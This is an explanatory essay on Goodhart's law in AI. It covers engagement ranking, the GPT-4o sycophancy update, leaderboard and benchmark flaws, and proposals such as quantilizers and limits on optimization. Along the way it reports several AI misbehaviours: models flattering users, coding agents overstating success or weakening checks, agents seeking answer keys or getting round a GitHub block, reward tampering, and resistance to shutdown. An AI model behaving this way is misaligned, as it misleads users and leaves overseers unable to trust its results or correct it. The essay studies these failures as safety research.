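Counts of detected gaming can't show on their own whether a remedy works, because they could also fall if models hid their gaming better. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and disclosed incidents of it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

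### Engagement as an objective

Social media companies must also choose a proxy when they decide which posts to show. They can't observe how much a user values a post, but they can record what the user does with it. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post, sharing it and staying on it for at least two minutes. It placed posts with high predicted engagement near the top.

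Whether engagement is a bad proxy depends partly on whose objective it stands for. A company that sells advertising may want engagement for its own sake. Critics usually complain that engagement is a poor proxy for what users want. The fact that angry posts attract more reactions does not alone prove this, since users may have chosen to follow angry people.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated these explanations by comparing two versions of each user's feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user rated these tweets in random order and said for each one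 whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the second set reflects the user's own choice of accounts, any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking.

The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the engagement feed scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
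| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| User's feeling about own political side after reading | +0.08 |
| User's feeling about the other side after reading | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, the ranking therefore improved the company's metric while showing users tweets they wanted less, which is consistent with a Goodhart effect. Across all topics, however, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose. Optimizing an imperfect proxy did some good here, and the case is more informative than AlphaGo because engagement and stated preference clearly differ. The researchers had registered the question in advance, so this favorable result was not singled out for publication.

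The comparison has only two settings, with engagement ranking and without it. It cannot show whether a weaker version of the ranking would have served users better, so it provides no evidence for or against a turning point.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets as 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the user wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed. The reduction came almost entirely from dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference might therefore reinforce people's existing views more than ranking by engagement does. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile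 content without showing users more from their own side.

Stated preference is also only one candidate for the true objective. A user who lingers on tweets she says she doesn't want gives conflicting evidence, like the woman who buys cigarettes and says she wants to quit. In Milli and colleagues' data, the two kinds of evidence disagree about political content and roughly agree elsewhere, but the data cannot establish which kind reflects the true objective.

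The study has other limits. The simulated feed drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The comparison covers a single moment. Over time, the algorithm influences which accounts people follow and what they post, so the chronological feed may already reflect some of its effect. Other researchers changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents, though such experiments cannot detect changes in what everyone else posts.

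### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a change to a reward directly affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started to restore the previous version the next day.

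OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

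A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer leads by

0.4(1 − *w*) − 0.6*w* = 0.4 − *w*.

When the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the combined reward is still higher for honest answers, but at 0.5 it is higher for flattering ones, and further training makes them more common. A developer who tested the signal only at a low weight would see no problem. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

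Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations mostly gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the model.

The user trial may have been a weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI's standard measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval would probably do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers had not improved. OpenAI says only that the trial lacked the right signals. The expert testers judged the model differently, which may be why they noticed something.

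Relying on short-term feedback probably contributed too. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on such feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them, and a rating given after each response can't measure that harm.

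This is strong evidence that a popular product developed a fault that its tests missed, because OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. The explanation is less certain, since OpenAI calls it an early assessment and gives no measurements. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI reports no version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated the signal's effect. In response, the company added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials looked good.

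Rogero also draws on OpenAI's own explanation for a more harmless case from 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned goblins more often, and OpenAI then used some of their outputs to train further models, which spread the habit. The goblins were easy to spot because they were absurd. If a reward model slightly favoured overconfident answers, that habit could spread in the same way and take much longer to find.

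Neither episode shows how often such behavior occurs. Rogero also describes a study in which Transluce, an AI research organization, examined transcripts of people using coding agents for real work. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. That rate covers one collection of transcripts and depends on where Transluce drew the line for "severe".

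### Benchmarks as targets

Developers compare their models on public benchmarks, and a high rank brings customers and press coverage. A benchmark score becomes a target whenever a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model or to decide what to train on.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The Arena converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which engineers also use to train reward models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

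This selective reporting is a case of regressional Goodhart, and it raises the published score even if every version is equally good. Suppose that each measured score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such errors averages about 20 points, so the top-scoring version would appear about 20 points better than it is. With three versions, the expected error is about 8.5 points. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

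They also found that providers received very unequal amounts of data. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available parameters shared an estimated 29.7%. To test whether this data helps, they trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

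Singh and colleagues interpret this as a route to overfitting, in which a model improves on the Arena without improving in general. The rise on ArenaHard does not prove this by itself, because Arena prompts are real requests, and a model trained on them might become more useful to the people who make them. To establish overfitting, one would also have to show that the gains do not carry over to other uses.

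Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to visitors unusually rarely. Because they have a stake in the results, their interpretation is worth checking, but the count of private versions does not depend on it.

### Contamination, retrieval and faulty tests

A benchmark can also be wrong without any optimization. To tell whether optimization caused an error, one can ask whether the error would exist if nobody had trained or selected models on the score. The luck that inflates the score of the best of 27 versions would not exist, because it comes from choosing the highest score. The Arena also stopped showing many older models to visitors without announcing it. Singh and colleagues count 205 such models, though the official list had only 47, and argue that these removals can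 break the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting errors would distort the ranking even if nobody trained or selected models on it, so they are measurement errors and not Goodhart effects.

Both kinds of error appeared together in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's report on the audit, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which is known as contamination. A model that remembers a published solution can raise its score without being able to solve a similar new problem. Contamination can happen by accident, since training data comes largely from the internet. But a developer who keeps whichever training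 data gives the best benchmark score will tend to keep contaminated data.

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The rate among the other tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI examined the ones where faults were most likely. Faulty tests are a measurement error that lowers the scores of good models. Contamination raises scores, so a total can look reasonable even when both errors are large.

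When a benchmark has faulty tests, strong selection for high scores can favor models that remember solutions or game the tests. Suppose the 82 faulty tests reject every correct solution except the one the original programmers wrote. A model that neither remembers those solutions nor games the tests can then score at most about 84%, while a model that does either can score higher. Once the best models approach 84%, choosing the highest scorer mostly selects for memory or gaming.

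Agents with internet access can look up an answer instead of remembering it. Rogero reports that Anthropic found 18 runs of a web-research benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and looked for the answer key, and that it found the key in two. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, where programmers publish much of their code, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

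Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of coding tasks. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If that is right, Opus 4.8's success rate without retrieval would lie between 37% of the reported rate, if it would have failed all of those tasks, and the full reported rate, if it would have solved them all. Running the same tasks again without access to the published solutions would show how much of the score depended on retrieval.

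## The argument for assuming that no objective is perfect

Designers often learn that a proxy was flawed only after they have optimized it. OpenAI's release tests did not measure flattery until users had complained about it, and the developers of the boat-race agent expected the game's points to reflect the goal. Designers could instead treat every objective as flawed from the start.

The conservative assumption is a working rule that any objective given to a system is imperfect. An electrician follows a similar rule when she treats a wire as live until she has tested it. Most of the wires may be dead, but mistaking a live one for dead could kill her. The rule can therefore be sensible even if a few objectives, such as winning at Go, are very nearly perfect.

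Researchers rarely state the rule exactly this way. Skalse and colleagues come close when they assume nothing about the path that training takes. They call this "conservative" but "reasonable because optimisation in state-of-the-art deep RL methods is poorly understood", and admit that it weakens their conclusions. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) concludes that "misspecification may be inevitable, but it need not be disastrous". OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* accepts that proxies are often necessary and warns against optimizing them too much.

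The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. Nobody can write down everything that people want from a system.
2. Training does not exactly achieve even the objective that the designers wrote.
3. Designers cannot locate the turning point beforehand.
4. Too much optimization costs more than too little.

An imperfect objective is a reason for restraint only if the designer does not know the point at which further optimization starts to make outcomes worse, and would lose a lot by passing it.

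### Values that nobody can write down

*Take Goodhart Seriously*, by Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David, gives the fullest version of the argument. They point out that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided. People also disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical. Even one person's choices are often inconsistent, so no single numerical ranking fits them all.

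Specifying the objective more carefully doesn't always help. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) points out that users choose a reward function based partly on what they believe about the agent. In its example, the user is confused about what some buttons do, so no reward function would both look correct to her and lead the agent to the outcome she wants. Even a system that perfectly recovered the reward she had in mind would not produce that outcome.

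The premise that no objective is perfect is easy to overstate, because a suitable objective exists in principle. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Leike and colleagues that, for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. To find that function, however, a designer would need to know what the system should do in every situation, which is easy for Go and very hard for a system that gives people advice.

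Inconsistent preferences are also a problem for Maier and colleagues' later use of theorems about the discrepancy between the proxy score and the true score. If a person has no consistent true score, that discrepancy is undefined.

### Training that misses its own target

Maier and colleagues define the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" as the belief that a trained model is the best solution to its written objective. They argue that this belief is almost always false because a network of limited size cannot represent every function, the training data are only a sample of real cases, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters.

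Let *L* be the loss on real cases. Let *f*\* be the best possible function, *b* the best network of the chosen design, *e* the network that best fits the training data, and *t* the network that training actually produces. Then

*L*(*t*) − *L*(*f*\*) = [*L*(*t*) − *L*(*e*)] + [*L*(*e*) − *L*(*b*)] + [*L*(*b*) − *L*(*f*\*)].

Maier and colleagues state that none of the three brackets can be negative, but *L*(*t*) − *L*(*e*) can be. The network that best fits the training data may have memorized accidental patterns in it, and a network whose training stopped earlier may do better on new cases. Suppose the losses are 0.10 for *f*\*, 0.12 for *b*, 0.20 for *e* and 0.15 for *t*. The brackets are then −0.05, 0.08 and 0.02. Their sum is 0.05, which is positive, so training still misses the optimum. The correction helps the case for restraint, because it shows that less optimization can bring a system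 closer to its written objective.

Missing the exact optimum may not matter much if, for example, a classifier mislabels only one picture in a million. Errors are more serious if they are concentrated in unfamiliar situations. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to associate foliage with insects and then fails to recognize insects on other backgrounds. Many functions fit any finite set of training data, and most of them differ from the best one on other inputs. Such errors could occur even with a perfect objective, so designers need to check the trained system as well as the objective.

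### Locating the turning point

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can express the true objective mathematically, so nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy between it and a proxy. This goes too far, because people can often measure something they cannot define. Milli and colleagues, for example, asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more of a tweet. But samples mostly reveal errors in ordinary outputs, and a proxy may fail only on outputs too rare to be sampled.

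A comment on Stuart Armstrong's essay *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example of how hard prediction can be. The true score is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *x*. At the start, *x* is 2 and *y* is 10. Because *y* has never changed, nobody has noticed that it matters. *x* and *y* draw on the same resources, so *x* + *y* cannot exceed some limit. The comment works out the case where the limit is 20, and the same formula gives the other rows of the table.

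| Limit on *x* + *y* | True score at *x* = 2 | True score at *x* = 10 | True score at *x* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 | 14 | Impossible |
| 20 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| None | 22 | 30 | 40 |

The designer should never start in the first case, should stop at *x* = 10 in the second, and should never stop in the third. The proxy score rises in the same way in all three, so she could not tell when to stop even if she knew that the true score was a weighted sum and that the proxy left out one term. She would need other evidence about whether the true score was rising. The premise is sound if it means that the proxy alone does not reveal the turning point.

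### When caution pays

Gans's three outputs can be used to compare the harm from too much optimization with the harm from too little. Suppose a designer does not know whether the bad answer, C, exists. If it does, the mean true scores are those calculated earlier. If it does not, and A and B are equally likely, best-of-*n* returns B only when every draw is B, so the mean true score is 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ.

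| | C exists | C does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.844 | 0.881 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.466 | 0.900 |
| Effect of choosing 4 instead of 100 | +0.378 | −0.019 |

If *p* is the probability that C exists, caution pays on average when

0.378*p* > 0.019(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.019/(0.019 + 0.378) ≈ 0.05.

A designer who thinks there is more than about a 5% chance of this flaw should therefore choose four draws over a hundred.

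The threshold is low because half the outputs are already A, so four draws nearly always find it and heavier optimization adds little. Suppose A has a probability of only 0.02 and B is the usual answer. If C does not exist, going from four draws to a hundred raises the mean true score from 0.623 to 0.860. If C does exist, also with a probability of 0.02, the score falls from 0.606 to 0.461. Stopping at four draws therefore loses 0.237 if there is no flaw and saves 0.145 if there is one, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a flaw is above 62%. Designers have the most reason to optimize hard when good outputs are rare, which is also when caution gives up the most true score.

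In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the true score fell in 19.3% of experiments. A stopping rule prevented every fall, but it often gave up a large share of the reward.

The argument is stronger when the damage can't be undone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function is wrong. The designers can correct the reward function immediately, but the equipment stays broken. If the loss in the rare-A example lasted ten times as long as the missed gain, the threshold would drop from 62% to 14%. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) similarly think that designers can tinker with a system that gives misleading answers, but not with one that might threaten humanity.

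Optimizing too little can also do lasting harm, for example when a less accurate medical system misses a cancer. The claim that too much optimization does more harm than too little therefore has to be judged for each use, and it is most plausible where a failure would be permanent.

### Correcting the objective and doubting it

The mildest conclusion from these premises is that designers should test and revise their objectives. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) recommends making proxies harder to exploit, monitoring systems for gaming, and building tools that help people correct their objectives. *Conservative Agency* treats the process as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it. The aim is to lose as little as possible over the whole game, as judged by the correct reward function. An agent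 should therefore avoid destroying things in one round that it may need in the next.

This conclusion requires only that objectives are sometimes wrong and most mistakes can be repaired. It is also compatible with the hope in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that, once a proxy is hard enough to game, pursuing the real objective becomes the easier way to score well. The proxy need not be perfect for this to work. In Gans's example, a slightly lower proxy score for C was enough to make stronger selection favour A.

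A stronger conclusion is that the system itself should be unsure of its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer usually chooses a reward that works in the situations they have in mind. When the system meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, it should consider which true objectives could have led the designer to write that reward, and avoid risks where those objectives differ. This goes beyond ordinary testing because the system has to allow for errors that nobody has found yet. The approach also depends on the system having a reasonable range of possible objectives to consider.

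### Limiting optimization

Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimization. They start from the results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and of Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which the outcome depends on the tails of the true score and of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true score. They claim that designers can avoid the strong case, where the true score falls as optimization continues, only if the discrepancy has the thinner tail. They think this is unlikely for a general-purpose system, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They therefore call the strong case "a plausible default".

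The theory does not support this step. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0, and with variances of 1 and 4. The error has the thicker tail, but an option with proxy score *m* has an expected true score of *m*/5. Selecting for a higher proxy score therefore still raises the expected true score, though inefficiently.

Having many unconstrained directions does not make a heavy tail likely either. If the total discrepancy is the sum of a hundred independent normal errors, it tends to be larger than any one of them, but it is still normal. A finite sum of errors can have a heavy tail only if at least one of the errors does. Maier and colleagues would need a reason other than the number of directions to expect such an error.

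Even heavy-tailed errors, if they are independent of the true score, only return that score to the average it would have without selection. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that how bad this is depends on the starting point. An agent that acts at random may be too incompetent to do much damage, but if the starting point is a language model before any safety training, returning to it means the training achieved nothing.

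The theorems also describe the limit in which selection becomes infinitely strict. Maier and colleagues treat training as selection from the possible trained models, with the fraction kept shrinking towards zero. Real training never reaches that limit, and their argument that training misses its optimum is a reason to expect it to stop well short.

Not knowing the tail therefore means only that designers cannot rule out harm. Maier and colleagues write that, without a mathematical description, the gaps are "indistinguishable from those that collapse into Goodhart's law failure modes", but they are equally indistinguishable from harmless gaps, including those in the benign regime. A designer has to estimate how likely a flaw is and compare the consequences. Calling harm the default assumes without evidence that harm is likely. Maier and colleagues also mention proxies that omit something important,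 which is a better argument because it does not depend on tails.

The last part of their argument concerns loss of control. A system that keeps running and acquires resources can score higher on almost any objective, so training might favour systems that resist correction, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Maier and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which models acted to avoid being shut down, but they also cite philosophers who dispute that it is inevitable. If the argument is right, a flaw in the objective would do far more harm, and caution would be justified even when a flaw is unlikely.

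They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. But they also argue that nobody can locate the turning point, so designers have nothing to measure the margin from. A usable limit would have to be based on something designers can observe, such as the range of outputs that people have checked.

### Building no maximizers

Jobst Heitzig, whose lab studies alternatives to maximizing agents, draws the strongest conclusion. He thinks nobody can specify human welfare well enough, since welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree. He also thinks a powerful agent that optimizes an objective could produce terrible outcomes unless the objective is almost perfectly aligned with welfare. Because AI systems may well become powerful, he concludes that people should prevent any powerful AI agent from optimizing any objective.

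Heitzig uses "optimizing" to mean searching for the maximum or minimum of a function, even an approximate or local one. Under a ban on optimizing, an agent may still improve things, for example by aiming for an expected result within a set range. He regards the ban as necessary but not sufficient, because a powerful agent that does not optimize can still do great harm.

Heitzig rejects as trivial the common reply that any agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximizing something. For any program, one can define a function that equals 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for everything else. The program then "maximizes" that function, but its behaviour did not come from a search for a maximum.

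A harder objection is that limited goals can also be dangerous. An agent told to make exactly a billion paperclips might take extreme measures to be more certain of success. Heitzig answers that the goal should include a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent does not maximize certainty either. He says he has seen no formal argument that a non-maximizing agent would be as likely to seek power as a maximizing one. He does not claim a proof that it would be less likely, so the question remains open.

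He assumes that imperfect optimization *can* go badly wrong, but the case for a complete ban also requires the claim that the risk outweighs the benefits. Gans's example supports limiting selection better than banning it, because even when C exists, best-of-4 does better than a single unselected answer.

### Mixing objectives instead of preparing for the worst

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong prefers to maximize a Bayesian mixture of several candidate objectives, which is their average weighted by probability. He argues against the more cautious approach of choosing the action whose lowest score on any candidate is as high as possible.

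In his model, some variables may be valuable in proportion to their amount. Others may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and others may be disastrous if they become negative, such as suffering. The system cannot identify which variables matter. Suppose only one of a trillion trillion possibly necessary variables is necessary. Under the worst-case rule, the system protects every one as if it were necessary. If one is already negative, the system will give up nearly everything else of value for a tiny chance of fixing it. Under the mixture, the system accounts for how unlikely each variable is to matter, so it can accept a small risk for a large benefit.

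The three-output example shows the same difference on a smaller scale. The worst-case rule gives four draws however unlikely C is, because four is best if C exists. The mixture gives nine draws if the chance of C is 5%, and eleven if it is 1%. At 1%, eleven draws give an average true score of 0.899, compared with 0.881 for four. The mixture is less cautious than the worst-case rule but still gives far fewer than a hundred draws.

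Armstrong's general argument is that any good reason for caution is also information a designer can put into the mixture. Someone who fears that the mixture will go wrong in a certain way can estimate how bad that would be and how much is worth giving up to avoid it. He says this argument is not fully proven.

A comment on the essay offers a counterexample. A driver has to cross ground where an opponent has hidden landmines in places she cannot predict. If she always takes the route she considers safest, an opponent who anticipates this will mine that route. With two routes and one mine, choosing at random limits her risk to one half. To find the best strategy, she has to consider which placement would be worst for her, because her opponent will choose it. This looks much more like the worst-case rule than an average over fixed probabilities.

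A search for high scores can find flaws in an ordinary objective even though nobody put them there on purpose. The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* warns, as Demski and Garrabrant do, that a wide enough search will also exploit flaws in a Bayesian's prior. Armstrong accepts part of this. If a system's objective covers only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of the two will make it account for happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong category can also be disastrous.

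The mixture is an objective that people wrote down, so the conservative assumption applies to it too. Armstrong has a strong case against the worst-case rule when designers can list the possibilities and roughly estimate their probabilities. His method does not protect against possibilities that nobody listed, so extra caution would be useful there.

### Whether the assumption guides any choice

Assuming that every objective is imperfect does not help a designer choose between two of them. *All I know is Goodhart* makes this problem precise. Suppose an agent knows each policy's proxy score and knows that there is a discrepancy between proxy and true scores, but thinks that positive and negative discrepancies are equally likely. Each policy's expected true score then equals its proxy score, so the agent still maximizes the proxy.

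Armstrong then adds the knowledge that maximizing the proxy does worse than some default policy. Let *M* be the proxy score and *D* the discrepancy, so that the true score is *M* − *D*. If π\* maximizes the proxy and π₀ is the default, then

*M*(π₀) − *D*(π₀) > *M*(π\*) − *D*(π\*), and so *D*(π\*) − *D*(π₀) > *M*(π\*) − *M*(π₀).

Suppose the proxy scores are 10 for π\* and 0 for π₀. The discrepancy of π\* must then exceed that of π₀ by more than 10 points, and the agent should no longer choose π\*. But a comment points out that this may reveal almost nothing about other policies. The agent could pick a very different policy that scores 9.9 on the proxy and exploits another flaw. A reply in the same discussion concedes that "you can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

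How much to optimize has to depend on something more specific than the assumption that no objective is perfect, such as the tail of the error distribution, which is the deciding factor in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, or how good a proxy the task allows. The assumption still rules out judging success by the proxy alone and building a system whose objective nobody can change, because both practices rely on the objective being right.

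### Reward and what a trained system pursues

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained on a reward will not necessarily try to get as much of it as possible. He describes reward as a signal that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. The trained network may end up with quite different goals, or with habits that do not amount to a goal. If he is right, a flaw in the reward function does not imply that the system will exploit that flaw to the extreme.

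The objection matters most for arguments about reward maximizers. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent capable of taking over the world would do so to control its own reward. This follows only to the extent that training produces an agent that maximizes expected reward. Maier and colleagues partly agree with Turner, since they also reject the standard description of reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximize reward. Rejecting that description makes it harder for them to predict which goal a system would pursue under strong optimization.

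However, Goodhart effects do not depend on the system wanting reward. Best-of-*n* has no goals, yet it selects Gans's answer C more and more often. The update to GPT-4o could increase flattery because training made flattering answers more probable. Some training may produce systems that do seek reward, as the model trained by Qi and colleagues did when it tampered with its own reward. Turner's argument therefore weakens predictions of extreme behaviour, but it does not make a flawed objective safe. It also gives designers another reason to examine what the system has learned, since they cannot find this out by reading the reward function.

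### A version that needs no exact true score

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth defends a version of the argument that does not depend on tails or on precise numbers for human values. He begins with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that completely optimizing a proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. The theorem does not show that this minimum is bad, so he looks for conditions under which it is.

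In his example, people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and the true score is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources cap 2ˣ + 2ʸ at 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a true score of 6.64. A system that maximizes *x* alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero.

| Starting state | True score at the start | True score after optimizing *x* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
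| *x* = 3, *y* = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| *x* = 2, *y* = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition holds in both cases, but only the first ends in a loss, so Neth finds the condition too weak to explain the harm. It is also too strong, because it excludes any true score with a lowest possible value, and optimizing a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

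He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Complete optimization of the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Complete optimization then leaves people worse off than at the start. Actual Balance holds in the first row of the table but not in the second.

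Neth's university example shows why Actual Balance is often plausible. A department that counts publications may benefit from publishing more papers of slightly lower significance. But if the significance of its papers fell to the minimum, no number of extra papers would make up for it.

These conditions require little of the true score. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states compare. A person can therefore accept the argument without believing that her values have exact numerical weights. This avoids the difficulty that inconsistent preferences create for Maier and colleagues.

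The argument describes where complete optimization ends, but Neth says it doesn't show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the rewarded ones. But if a website's revenue depends on its users' well-being, letting well-being collapse will reduce revenue too, so a system that maximizes revenue has some reason to protect well-being.

Neth describes a broader dilemma for decision theory, which recommends choosing whatever maximizes a utility function. People usually cannot write down the true function, and maximizing a simpler substitute will eventually do harm. He applies this dilemma to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism. It also applies to the break-even calculation above, because the scores and the chance of a flaw are rough estimates.

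He is not convinced by the reply that a rational agent need only have consistent preferences, because a system with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone. Using several proxies helps, but all of them may omit the same thing. He is more sympathetic to what he calls "chill optimization", in which people optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and look for a better proxy before continuing.

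To do this, they need to know only whether the true score is rising or falling, not its exact value. Even that can be difficult, because the harm may appear late or something other than the system may have caused it. The method also works only if the system lets people switch it off, although Neth thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

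## Training methods and agent designs built on that assumption

Neth's "chill optimization" relies on people noticing when things get worse. Other researchers have tried to build restraint into the system itself, so that a flawed proxy does limited damage even if nobody has found the flaw. Their methods come with guarantees that hold even if the objective is wrong, but each one requires the designer to trust something else, such as a record of how people normally do the task.

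### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution *D* over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of these at random in proportion to *D*. With *q* = 1 it imitates *D*, and as *q* approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action in *D*.

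Keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/*q*. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm from action *a*, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under *D*.

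If actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause 0.001 units of harm on average and *q* = 0.05, the quantilizer's actions cause at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 units on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

Gans's three outputs show how the bound works. The proxy ranks the bad answer, C, first and A second. For any *q* between 0.02 and 0.51, the quantilizer returns C with probability 0.02/*q* and A otherwise, so the mean true score is 0.9 − 0.01/*q*. With *q* = 0.5 the mean is 0.88, above the best-of-*n* peak of 0.844. With *q* = 0.05 it is 0.70, below the mean of 0.743 without selection, and with *q* = 0.02 the quantilizer always returns C. The bound limits how much more common C becomes, but a poorly chosen *q* can still give a lower mean score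 than no selection.

Best-of-*n* has a similar bound, because the chance that an output appears among *n* draws is at most *n* times its original probability. Best-of-20 therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 20, the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05. *When to use quantilization* explains that this quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score of any strategy that makes no action more than 20 times as likely.

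The cap is also stricter than a KL penalty. In the example based on Kwa and colleagues' proof, the new policy made some outputs ten million times as likely while increasing the KL divergence only slightly. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 could make them at most 20 times as likely.

### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

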